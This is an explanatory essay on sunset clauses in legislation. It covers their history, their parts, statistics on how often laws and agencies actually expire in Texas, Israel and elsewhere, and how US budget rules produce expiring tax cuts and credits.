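# Sunset clauses and self-dissolving institutions: how often expiry binds and how to write one that does

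## What a sunset clause is and what it means for one to bind

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, a power or a public body on a stated date, or when a stated event occurs, unless someone renews it. Legislatures attach sunset clauses to emergency powers, tax breaks, surveillance laws and policy experiments. Some treaties, constitutions and charters of charitable foundations have comparable end dates. An ordinary statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, but one with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters act to keep it. American lawyers long called these provisions duration clauses and paid them little attention, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the first systematic analysis of the subject.

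Sunset clauses have a mixed record. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) examined terrorism and Covid-19 laws and found that end dates had often failed to keep contentious powers temporary or to prompt a serious review. This is partly because a law can expire while the power it created continues. An American statute with a one-sentence sunset clause is an example.

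### The five parts of a clause

In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, the US Congress created a type of prosecutor whom the president's appointees did not control. When a case involved high officials, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, could ask a panel of three federal judges to appoint an outside lawyer, later called an independent counsel. Congress authorized the arrangement for five years at a time. The last version of its sunset clause, from 1994, is still in the U.S. Code (2020) under the heading *Termination of effect of chapter*. It settles, either explicitly or by omission, the five things every sunset clause must settle.

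| Part | Question | Answer in the independent counsel law |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | Which law, power or body stops? | The whole chapter on independent counsels |
| Trigger | What date or event ends it? | Five years after enactment on June 30, 1994 |
| Default rule | What happens if nobody acts? | The chapter ceases to be effective |
| Renewal | Who may continue it, and how? | Nothing stated, so Congress, by an ordinary act |
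| Savings clause | What outlives the end date? | Cases already before a counsel, for as long as that counsel thinks necessary |

Sunset clauses commonly don't mention renewal. In American federal law, renewal then requires a new act, which both houses must pass and the president must sign, unless two thirds of each house override a veto. A savings clause is easier to overlook. It is a transition provision that lets orders, cases or powers continue after the law behind them has expired. In this statute, it left the decision to stop largely with the holder of the power. However, another section of the U.S. Code, *Removal of an independent counsel; termination of office*, let the judges close an office whose work was substantially complete, and required them to consider doing so within two years of the appointment and again at later intervals.

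David Barrett became independent counsel in 1995 to investigate Henry Cisneros, then President Clinton's housing secretary. The independent counsel law expired in June 1999, but the investigation continued. Cisneros pleaded guilty that year to one misdemeanor and paid a $10,000 fine, yet the judges did not order Barrett to close the investigation until 2003. Barrett's final report came out in 2006, 11 years after the work began and at a cost of more than $21 million, as PBS reported. Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can also continue after its statute expires.

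### What can happen on the date

Renewal is a decision to continue something past its end date, either for a further term or permanently. Congress renewed the independent counsel law for a further term in 1983 and again in 1987. Gersen gives an example of permanent renewal, a 1980s stopgap that required bankrupt companies to keep paying their retirees' medical benefits. Congress made it permanent in 1988.

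If the end date passes without renewal, the law lapses on paper, but what it did may continue by other means. The independent counsel law first lapsed in December 1992, after years of complaint about the length and cost of the Iran-Contra investigation. About a year later, the Whitewater affair, which concerned the Clintons' land dealings in Arkansas, created demand for an independent prosecutor. Attorney General Janet Reno appointed one on her own authority, with powers nearly identical to those in the expired law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002). Congress then revived the law. Before it lapsed again on June 30, 1999, Reno told reporters that replacement rules would be ready by July 1, according to CBS News. The Justice Department issued them on July 9.

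When the law lapsed for the second time, in 1999, Barrett and the other counsels with open cases kept the same powers under the savings clause. For new cases, similar but considerably weaker rules replaced the old ones. The Attorney General now chose the special counsel, defined the case and could overrule the counsel's decisions. Whether the expiry ended the power therefore depends on how one describes the power. Prosecutors from outside the Justice Department continued to investigate, but judges could no longer appoint one whom the Attorney General could not overrule. A drafter needs to decide how to describe the power before writing the end date. It also matters whose power is ending, because the 1999 expiry removed a check on the executive and returned authority to the Attorney General.

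A sunset clause binds if, after the law expires, nobody exercises the power under the old law or a substitute. The federal ban on semiautomatic assault weapons and large ammunition magazines, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year term, is a clear case. Members introduced bills to extend it, widen it and make it permanent, and in March 2004 the Senate approved a ten-year extension as an amendment to another bill, which then failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. Congress did not replace the ban, which ended along with its regulations on September 13, 2004, as the federal firearms bureau, ATF, announced in *Changes in Federal Law as of September 13, 2004*.

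Renewing a law can also be a success, because the power may still be needed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, although members of both parties in both chambers wanted to renew it and a House committee voted that year, without dissent, to extend it to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes how one Senate committee chairman, Rand Paul, held up its renewal. Counting every lapse as a success would include this one, though few of those involved thought the need had passed. Gersen cites an example of the opposite error, a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

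Counting lapses therefore captures at most part of whether sunset clauses bind. A clause may still bind even if the law has passed through ten hard-fought renewals. It binds if the people deciding could have refused to renew the law, and if the power would have stopped had they refused.

### From Roman dictators to the sunset movement

Time limits on power are far older than the term "sunset clause". The Roman Republic limited consuls to one year in office and dictators, magistrates appointed for an emergency, to six months. The six-month limit lasted until Sulla, and later Julius Caesar, became dictator for longer terms. Molloy and colleagues note that English statutes carried end dates by 1500. By the 1770s, most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees that reported which temporary laws needed renewing.

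The US Constitution sets one such limit by barring Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended it in *Federalist* 26, one of the essays written to win ratification. He argued that the rule would oblige legislators to debate at least every two years whether to keep an army, and to vote on it in front of their constituents. Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. He reasoned that an army large enough to threaten liberty would have to grow by stages, and would need "a continued conspiracy for a series of time". Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A later legislature might repeal a policy that is plainly against the public interest even without an expiry date, and members may pass a temporary measure with less care because it is temporary.

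Thomas Jefferson went much further, arguing in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He wrote that every constitution and every law should therefore expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right". Madison objected on practical grounds that generations do not begin and end on fixed dates, and that the approach of each expiry would bring lobbying, faction and instability. But he did not oppose end dates in principle, and in the First Congress he successfully proposed one for the Impost Act, a revenue law.

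The word "sunset" caught on in the 1970s, when the citizens' group Common Cause and other critics of bureaucracy asked states to close each agency on a set date unless the legislature reviewed it and voted to keep it. The first state act passed in 1976, and about half the states adopted some version. Enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took agencies and legislators a great deal of time and seemed to yield little. In 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi judged that only trivial regulations had gone, and that legislatures would probably have repealed those anyway. Congress debated a general sunset law for federal agencies but never passed one. Texas kept its system and now has decades of results.

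### Why legislatures pass temporary laws

Gersen observes that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing: a temporary law expires, while a permanent one stays in force. The legislature can still extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but passing any legislation is hard, so the default has large effects.

The first of these concerns information. Legislators who act just after a disaster or a terrorist attack know little about the risk and face a frightened public. A temporary law lets them respond at once and decide again later, when there is more evidence and less fear. It also gives lobbyists a reason not to mislead legislators, because they will have to come back to ask for renewal. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop after any stage. He recommends temporary law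 as the normal choice for newly recognised risks.

When a temporary law is used as an experiment, its expiry date can distort the results. Firms that expect a tax break to end will invest before it does, so the break looks more effective than it would be as a permanent measure. Firms that face a costly new rule may wait for it to expire, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. Legislators who trust such results will misjudge which laws to keep. Gersen concludes that temporary laws are more useful for learning when the missing knowledge comes from outside, for instance from scientific research, than when it comes from watching people adapt to the law.

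Hamilton's reason for end dates was renewed debate, which also lets a legislature decide what its successors will have to discuss. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of the committee chairs in Congress. The drawback for the enacting legislature is that its successors may rewrite the law when it comes up for renewal.

The remaining reason for making a law temporary is to control the executive. If an agency with permanent authority drifts from what the legislature intended, stopping it takes a new law, which the president may veto. When that authority is about to expire, the agency has to ask the legislature to renew it. Gersen therefore expects more temporary laws when different parties hold Congress and the presidency.

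Governments often have less high-minded reasons for making a law temporary. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019), a study of the Israeli parliament, found that governments used end dates to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. The clauses may not explain the difference, since urgent bills may both attract end dates and pass easily. But the result fits a familiar bargain, in which opponents accept a power they dislike in exchange for a promise that it will end.

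### The commitment problem

A sunset clause promises that a law will end, but whoever can set the end date can usually move it. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. Gersen observes that legislators can almost never guarantee that a law will last, since any later legislature can amend or repeal it. For the same reason, they can almost never guarantee that it will end.

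The cyber information law shows how little effort an extension takes. Its original end date in the U.S. Code was September 30, 2025. After it lapsed, Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown, with a new end date of January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). The next extension only changed the date in the clause to September 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Another funding bill then moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). By early November, banks and utilities were asking Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law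 through defense authorization*).

The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether people expect the law to end on its date. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to some industry, and the industry discounts each later year by a factor δ, a number below one. A permanent law is then worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* and so on, which Gersen sums to *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the total is 10*v*. A five-year law that is certain to end is worth about 4.1*v*. If the industry instead expects a nine-in-ten chance of renewal every five years, the value is 4.1*v*/(1 − 0.9δ⁵), or about 8.7*v*, and the industry has reason to invest and lobby almost as if the law were permanent. The length of the term matters too. Opponents of a three-year law can save their effort for the expiry, whereas Gersen expects both sides to treat a ten-year law as permanent until the date is close.

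An end date does shift the ability to block from a law's supporters to its opponents. Elbridge Gerry pointed out in the 1789 debate over the Impost Act that without a sunset clause, the president or a single house could block a repeal. With one, opponents in either house can block renewal, and a president can veto it, so its supporters need two thirds of each house. The clause is a stronger commitment the more renewal depends on people who gain nothing from the power the law grants.

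Even then, the strength of a veto depends on which bill carries the renewal. Paul has refused a long renewal of the cyber law unless it comes with a ban on government pressure over online speech, and so far no long renewal has passed. Short extensions have still passed because they were included in bills that fund the whole government. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in information sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

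## Estimating how often laws and agencies end on schedule

Published estimates of how often sunset clauses end a law or agency range from about 7 percent to 78 percent. The low figure is the share of Texas agency reviews that ended in outright abolition. The high figure is the share of a group of temporary Israeli laws that were no longer in force when a researcher checked. Neither figure measures how often expiry binds, because a closed agency's powers can pass to another agency and a permanent law can replace a temporary one.

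### State agencies in Texas and elsewhere

Texas law gives most state agencies a date on which they will close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission examine whether the state still needs the agency. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing and makes recommendations. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, equal to 7 percent of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions, which brings the total to 16 percent.

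These are rates per review, and they understate the chance that an agency is eventually abolished. The commission's guide, *Sunset in Texas* (2025), reports 134 entities due for review over the next 12 years. If the list had always been that long, each entity would have gone through four or five reviews by now. An agency that survives four reviews is counted four times in the denominator, but an abolished agency is counted only once in the numerator. Adding the 96 abolished agencies and programs to the 134 surviving entities gives 230, of which about four in ten have been abolished. This figure is rough because some of the 96 were only programs inside an agency and the legislature has changed the list many times.

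The denominator also includes bodies that the review cannot close, such as river authorities and agencies that the Texas constitution created. These made up nine of the 12 entities under review in the 2024-25 cycle, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025). Of the five agencies that the commission lists as "continued" in 2025, three had not been at risk of closure. The share of such bodies over all 603 reviews is probably much smaller, because the 2024-25 cycle covered a historically low number of entities and included the last four of 18 river authorities that the legislature had placed under review in 2015. The official results don't count these bodies separately.

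The prison department, the information technology department and the Texas Lottery Commission could have closed that year. The Sunset Advisory Commission recommended keeping all three, although its review found that the Lottery Commission was often passive in critical functions. The legislature continued the two departments but did not pass the bill to continue the Lottery Commission. A separate act moved the state lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. One agency in three therefore ended, or one in 12 counting every review. Texas still has a lottery, so the rate is zero if an agency counts as ended only when its work stops.

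Counting only agencies also misses the smaller things that a review removes. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the review process ended 68 types of license, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 businesses and people had held them.

Rates in other states depend heavily on what kind of body comes up for review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. The states eliminated 104 boards or laws, or 21 percent. Ohio accounted for 79 of those because it reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than any other state. The rate is 11 percent without Ohio and 7 percent without Ohio and Texas. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in a combined 48 reviews. The Ohio figure is fairly consistent with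 Calabresi's 1982 complaint that sunset laws removed only trivial things.

Many of the boards that survive are changed. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found 12 renewals, seven of them with significant changes. Some changes come close to abolition. After a 2002 review, Maryland closed its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with an electric current, because there were too few licensees to pay for it. A committee under the state nursing board took over, and electrologists still needed a license.

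By 2010 five states had repealed their sunset laws and Rhode Island's had become inactive, and Florida repealed its own in 2011. Under a broad definition, which includes states that only attach end dates to particular laws, just Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota had never had one. Workload is one likely reason for the repeals, since a single review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours. Another is that early reviews may have dealt with the worst agencies, leaving little to find in later reviews.

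### Temporary laws in Israel

The most detailed study of temporary laws is Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), which covers Israel's parliament, the Knesset. A longer Hebrew article by Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה* ("The finest hour of temporary provisions"), repeats its main results and adds newer counts. They treated a law as temporary if its title contained the Hebrew words for "temporary provision", which official drafting guides require. This method misses some laws that have only a few temporary sections.

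Temporary laws have become common in Israel. The Knesset passed 23 of them in its first decade, 3.9 percent of all its laws, and 172 between 2009 and June 2018, or 12.8 percent. The pandemic and a political deadlock then pushed the share far higher. In eight months of 2020, 50 of the 74 laws the Knesset passed were temporary, according to *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020), published by the Israeli news site Shomrim.

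Bar-Siman-Tov followed 68 temporary laws, the oldest from the early decades of the state. By March 2016, 53 had expired and 15 were still in force, five of them after more than ten years. Bar-Siman-Tov presented this result in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* as evidence against legal scholars' common assumption that temporary laws become permanent in practice.

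Ending on schedule is a stricter test, and fewer of the laws met it. The Knesset extended 30 of the 68 at least once, and 20 of those more than once. At most 38 laws, or 56 percent, ended on their original date, and the number is lower if any of the 38 were still in their first term. Among the 46 laws that stated a fixed date or number of years, the planned term averaged 20 months. The average age of all 68, measured in March 2016 or at expiry if earlier, was five years. These averages cover different groups, so their ratio would be misleading, but overruns were evidently long.

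A few of Israel's temporary laws have lasted far longer than planned. A 1964 law on registering public housing was supposed to last only until builders had finished certain projects, but the Knesset kept moving the date in the law's definition of "public housing", and the law was still in force 54 years later. In 2003, during the second intifada, the Knesset passed a one-year ban on family reunification in Israel with residents of the Palestinian territories. Some members said they voted for it only because it was temporary. By June 2018 the Knesset had amended or extended the ban 19 times.

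Many of the laws that expired may have been bound to expire anyway. Of the 68, ten dealt with one-off events, such as financing a single election or celebrating the country's tenth anniversary, and so didn't need renewal. Another 27 responded to problems that legislators considered temporary, such as inflation or a security emergency, and 12 were experiments.

If all ten one-off laws expired, then 43 of the other 58 did too, or 74 percent, so excluding the one-off laws barely changes the rate. If every law aimed at a passing problem also expired, 16 of the remaining 31 laws did, or about half. That second assumption is too generous, since the family reunification ban was one of those laws. The finding that most of the laws expired holds up, but the rate for laws whose purpose did not fade by itself could be nearer to 50 percent than to 78.

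It is less certain that the policies ended. Bar-Siman-Tov checked each law's latest end date and whether the Knesset had extended it, so a temporary law would count as expired even if a permanent one replaced it. One example is a 2001 trial that let men volunteer for civilian national service. After three years the government called the trial a success but asked to keep it temporary. The welfare ministry wanted to keep checking its cost, and the finance ministry cited the number of dropouts, which the law had never mentioned as a test. The Knesset made the scheme permanent in 2006.

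An expired law can also be easy to revive. A temporary law reduced an allowance for public employees in 2009 and 2010. When it expired, the finance ministry asked the Knesset not to remove it from the statute book. Moshe Gafni, who chaired the finance committee, suspected that ministers wanted to bring the cut back later by "extending" the old law, which would attract less attention than a new one.

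For the same 68 laws in the same month, the national legislation database listed 23 as in force, a commercial database listed 18, and Bar-Siman-Tov's own check found 15. The counts differ partly because some laws mix temporary and permanent sections, and partly because of vague drafting. Of the 68 laws, 22 tied their end to an event instead of a date, and for some of these it was hard to tell when the event had happened. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit caution that the 68 laws may not be representative of all temporary laws in Israel.

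### Regulations in Australia

Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most federal regulations and similar instruments lapse on the first April 1 or October 1 after the tenth anniversary of their registration. A department that wants to keep one must remake it, but may reuse the old text. The Attorney-General can postpone the date for a limited time, or align the dates of related instruments so that officials can review them together.

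The default makes the raw lapse rate nearly useless. If a department reissues a regulation word for word, the old version has lapsed on schedule, but nothing has changed for the people it governs. A meaningful rate would separate regulations that disappeared from those that were reissued in shorter form and those that were reissued unchanged. The same caution applies to any system in which renewal requires a new law or rule.

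### Agencies with no end date

A rate of 7 or 16 percent means little unless we know how often agencies close when no sunset clause applies to them. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 organizations that existed within the US executive branch in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. Their risk of closing was therefore about 0.3 percent a year.

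Kaufman compared two dates, so his sample left out every agency that the government set up after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis answered him in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which follows federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 62 percent had ended by 1997, and the risk of closure rose when an agency's political opponents gained power. If new agencies appeared at an even pace and always faced the same risk, between 4 and 5 percent of those still operating closed each year.

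Spread over 12 years, the Texas rate is about 0.6 percent a year for outright abolition and 1.4 percent when mergers are included. Both figures are higher than Kaufman's rate and well below Lewis's, but the groups differ too much to show clearly whether an end date makes an agency more likely to close. Kaufman's sample included many established bureaus, whereas Lewis's agencies were all new at the start, when closure may be more likely. A fair test would compare similar agencies of the same age, some with end dates and some without.

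| What was counted | Period | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas reviews that led to outright abolition (Sunset Advisory Commission) | 1977–2025 | 42 of 603 | 7% |
| The same, with mergers and transfers | 1977–2025 | 96 of 603 | 16% |
| Reviews in 11 states that eliminated a board or law (Baugus and Bose) | Various years, 2005–2014 | 104 of 505 | 21% |
| The same, without Ohio | Various years, 2006–2014 | 25 of 231 | 11% |
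| Israeli temporary laws no longer in force (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit) | Checked March 2016 | 53 of 68 | 78% |
| The same laws, never extended | Checked March 2016 | 38 of 68 | 56% |
| US federal organizations, mostly without end dates (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | 27 of 175 | 15% |
| New US federal agencies, mostly without end dates (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | Not comparable | 62% |

The table leaves out American national emergencies, which presidents renew themselves, and federal spending authorizations, which can expire while the spending goes on.

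### How long a renewable agency can expect to last

The Texas figures allow a simple estimate of how long an agency lasts. If each review has probability *p* of ending in abolition, an agency survives *n* reviews with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it is abolished after 1/*p* reviews on average. With *p* at 7 percent, that is about 14 reviews. At one review every 12 years, the agency lasts about 170 years on average, and it has an almost even chance of surviving its first ten reviews, which take 120 years.

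Small changes in the inputs change the estimate a lot. Counting mergers and transfers as endings raises *p* to 16 percent and cuts the expected life to 75 years. If a quarter of the 603 reviews concerned bodies that could not be abolished, the risk for the rest was 9.3 percent, which gives about 130 years. If a drafter shortens the term so that reviews come every four years, the same 7 percent gives 57 years, but only if each review remains as likely to end the agency. Legislators who have just examined an agency may well renew it with little scrutiny the next time.

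A more serious problem is that the formula applies the same risk to every agency. For example, 80 of 100 agencies might be like the prison department and never close, while the other 20 are vulnerable, each with a 35 percent chance of abolition at every review. Seven agencies, or 7 percent, would close in the first round. The rate would then fall to about 5 percent in the second round, 3 percent in the third and 2 percent in the fourth, because fewer vulnerable agencies remain. Pooling all four rounds gives a rate of 4.5 percent and a predicted life of nearly 270 years. That prediction is wrong for every agency, since the vulnerable ones last 34 years on average and the rest last indefinitely.

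Real agencies surely differ in the same way, though less sharply. The pooled Texas rate probably understates the risk to a new or unpopular body at its first review and overstates it for one that has survived three. Texas has also had time for only four full cycles since 1977, so any estimate of 170 years is mostly extrapolation.

Selection also distorts the estimate, and it is hard to tell in which direction. The Texas legislature decides which agencies have a sunset date, and can change the dates at every session. It exempts most courts and universities. If strong agencies get themselves removed from the list, those that remain are weaker than average, and the measured rate overstates how often agencies in general would be abolished. Legislators can also close an unpopular agency without waiting for its review, or decline to create one that they expect to fail. Neither decision adds to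 the count of abolitions, although the second may be partly due to the sunset law.

The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clause. It is more useful to ask how often bodies of the same kind and age have ended on schedule, and whether anyone with a vote on renewal wants this one to end.

### Effects on spending and growth

Sunset laws might do good even when few agencies close, because the prospect of a review could make the remaining agencies cheaper or better. The Sunset Advisory Commission estimates that its own process has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for each dollar the state has given it. But Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose describe, found that states with sunset laws spent only slightly less per person than other states, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both results could be true if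 the states that adopted sunset laws were more wasteful to begin with.

The boldest claim comes from *An iridescent sunset*, which Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. They compared states that adopted sunset laws with states that did not, using roughly 60 years of data. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt writes that adoption was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains tended to taper off after about five years. Quandt attributes this to the first reviews clearing a backlog of weak agencies, after which the others learn how to survive.

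A 27 percent effect over ten years is hard to believe, because it means about 2.4 percentage points of additional growth a year, which would more than double the usual growth of American income per person. It is hard to see how closing a few boards and tidying up others could do this, particularly if state spending hardly changed. Lighter regulation could account for some growth, but the evidence is thinner for the sunset laws that four states adopted for the rules themselves. Tennessee has the best result, a gain of about $3,000 per person.

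States also did not adopt sunset laws at random. Colorado and Texas passed theirs in 1976 and 1977, during an energy boom that favored states with oil and gas, so a comparison that did not account for the boom would attribute its effects to the sunset law. According to Quandt's summary, the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison leaves out states without a good match, and some groups of adopters show negative effects.

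The result also has promoters with a stake in it. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a policy group, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies. The Archbridge Institute summary uses the findings to recommend more sunset reviews, with end dates for regulations as well as agencies. It says sunset laws work when the threat of expiry is credible, and advises states to require a vote for every renewal and avoid automatic extensions. That advice is sensible whatever the true effect on growth, but a difference in results between states does not show that credibility caused it. Testing that would require a measure of how credible the threat was in each state, independent of how its economy did afterward.

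## Telling a real limit from a bargaining device: expiring tax cuts and budget rules

Legislators sometimes put an end date in a law they intend to keep. The date may lower the law's official cost, get it past a procedural rule or win over a few opponents, and the sponsors count on a later vote to remove it. A good test is whether they would have chosen the same date if a permanent law had been just as easy to pass. American tax law is useful for applying this test because budget rules make permanence harder for some provisions than for others in the same act.

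### How the Byrd rule produces end dates

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block them. Reconciliation is a procedure that limits debate on tax and spending bills, so a simple majority can pass them. Congress first adopts a budget resolution, which instructs committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts over a fixed period, usually ten years, called the budget window. Each committee then writes its part of the bill, called a title, and Congress normally combines the titles into one bill.

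By the mid-1980s, committees were using reconciliation to pass measures that had little to do with the budget. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 such items in one bill, and the Senate adopted a rule against "extraneous" matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists the rule's six tests, one of which explains many of the end dates in tax law. A provision fails that test if it would raise spending or cut revenue and the title of the bill in which it appears would add to the deficit in any year after the budget window.

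The rule applies only if a senator objects to a particular passage. The presiding officer then decides, with advice from the Senate's parliamentarian. A successful objection removes only that passage from the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid. By 2022, senators had raised 83 objections under the six tests and won 73 of them at least in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*.

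A tax cut that ends inside the budget window loses little or no revenue afterward, so an end date is the simplest way to comply with the rule. The rule can also block a sunset clause. In 2003 Senator Jeff Sessions proposed a 2015 end date for some permanent tax increases that helped pay for temporary tax cuts. The window closed in 2013, so his amendment would have added to later deficits, and an objection under the rule blocked it.

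The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act shows the rule's effect most clearly. Congress paired a cut in the corporate tax rate with other changes that raised enough revenue to cover it, so the cut could be permanent. It did not find enough revenue to cover the cuts in individual income tax, so it set those to expire after 2025. Few supporters probably thought that companies needed lower rates permanently but families needed them for only eight years. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the end dates reduced the act's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Budget watchdogs said at the time that Congress would probably renew the cuts.

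### What a short extension costs on paper

The official cost estimate for a bill, known as its score, adds up the bill's effects over the budget window. If a tax credit costs the government $10 billion a year, extending it for one year has a score of $10 billion, and extending it for ten years has a score of $100 billion. Ten one-year extensions also cost $100 billion, but legislators never have to vote for more than $10 billion at a time.

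A short extension is also easier to pay for on paper. Suppose the credit costs $10 billion a year, and Congress matches each one-year extension with a new fee that raises $1 billion a year for ten years. Each fee covers its extension in full over the ten-year budget window. After ten extensions, though, the credit has cost $100 billion and the fees have raised only $55 billion, because all but the first still have years left to run. The government borrows to cover the gap until the other $45 billion arrives over the following nine years.

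### The tax cuts of 2001, 2003 and 2017

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010. Center Forward (2025), a policy group, also traces that date to the Byrd rule. The act abolished the federal estate tax for people who died in 2010 and restored it for those who died in 2011, which made little sense as policy. A 2003 act lowered taxes on dividends and capital gains until the end of 2008, and Congress later extended those cuts through 2010.

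In December 2010 Congress extended nearly all the cuts for two more years. They expired at the end of 2012, and on January 1, 2013 Congress passed an act that made most of them permanent. Income tax rates went back up only on income above $400,000 for single people and $450,000 for couples.

The end date had some effect. President Obama wanted to end the cuts for high earners, but a Republican House would not have passed a repeal. Because the cuts were due to expire, he could get part of what he wanted by refusing to sign a full extension. The 2001 act's supporters had accepted an end date to make it easier to pass, and in doing so gave a future opponent this power.

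In July 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses and the presidency, they made most of the 2017 individual tax cuts permanent, again through reconciliation. The usual method would have scored this as a loss of trillions of dollars, because taxes were due to rise in 2026 under existing law. It would also have failed the Byrd rule's test for later years. Senate Republicans instead measured the cost against existing policy, as if the cuts had never been due to expire, so continuing them appeared to cost nothing. The budget blogger fedbudgetguy complained in *The Senate's "Byrd Rule" Explained* that the Senate Budget Committee was ignoring the estimates of Congress's nonpartisan tax staff.

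The Senate therefore counted the end date in 2017, which lowered the estimated cost of the cuts, and disregarded it in 2025, when counting it would have raised the estimate. Neither estimate it relied on included the cost of these cuts after 2025. If the Senate uses the same method again, legislators can renew an expiring tax cut at no official cost, so the Byrd rule will give them much less reason to treat an end date as real.

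### Tax extenders and the research credit

Tax extenders are a group of smaller tax breaks, several dozen at their peak, that Congress renewed together every year or two. One of the largest was a credit for companies that increase their spending on research. Congress created it in 1981, set it to expire at the end of 1985, and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in December 2015.

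The credit lapsed repeatedly during those 34 years, and Congress restored it retroactively every time except for a one-year gap from July 1995 to June 1996. In December 2014 Congress revived the credit for 2014 only, so it expired again within two weeks.

A retroactive credit pays companies for research they have already done. It can have encouraged that research only if the companies expected Congress to restore it and so treated the end date as a formality. If they took the date seriously, the government paid them for work they would have done anyway. Either way, we can learn little from the renewals about whether the credit was worth having. A legislature that wanted to know would have set a term long enough to measure the effect on research, and asked for the results before voting on renewal. Congress came closer to this with the 1994 assault weapons ban, when it directed the Attorney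 General to study the ban's effect on violent and drug trafficking crime.

### A benefit that did end

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, gives tax credits to people who buy their own insurance. In the American Rescue Plan of 2021, Congress increased the credits and extended them to people with higher incomes. It then moved the end date of this enhancement to December 31, 2025 in the Inflation Reduction Act, according to CBPP's *Health Insurance Premium Spikes Imminent as Tax Credit Enhancements Set to Expire*. Democrats passed both acts through reconciliation without Republican votes. They did not want the enhancement to end, just as Republicans did not want the 2017 tax cuts to end.

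By 2025 Democrats no longer controlled the renewal. The Republican tax act that July extended many expiring provisions but left out the health credits, as Leddy notes in *Concerns Grow as Premium Tax Credit Sunset Looms*. Democrats forced a 43-day government shutdown over the issue, according to Swenson (2026) in *Health subsidies expire, launching millions of Americans into 2026*. In December the Senate rejected both an extension and an alternative, as Breheny and Rosenow (2025) report in *Congress delays action on ACA enhanced premium tax credits*. The extension won 51 of the 60 votes it needed, and the enhanced credits expired on schedule.

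In January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension of the enhanced ACA credits, but congressional leaders left it out of that month's funding deal, according to Health Capital Topics' *ACA Subsidy Extension Update*. By then a majority of each chamber had voted to continue the credits, but they had still lapsed.

About 22.1 million people had insurance through the program in February 2025, and 19.2 million a year later. The federal health department suggested that a crackdown on fraudulent enrollment could explain the drop. Cynthia Cox of KFF, a health research group, pointed to higher premiums, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise*. The two changes overlapped, so both could have contributed.

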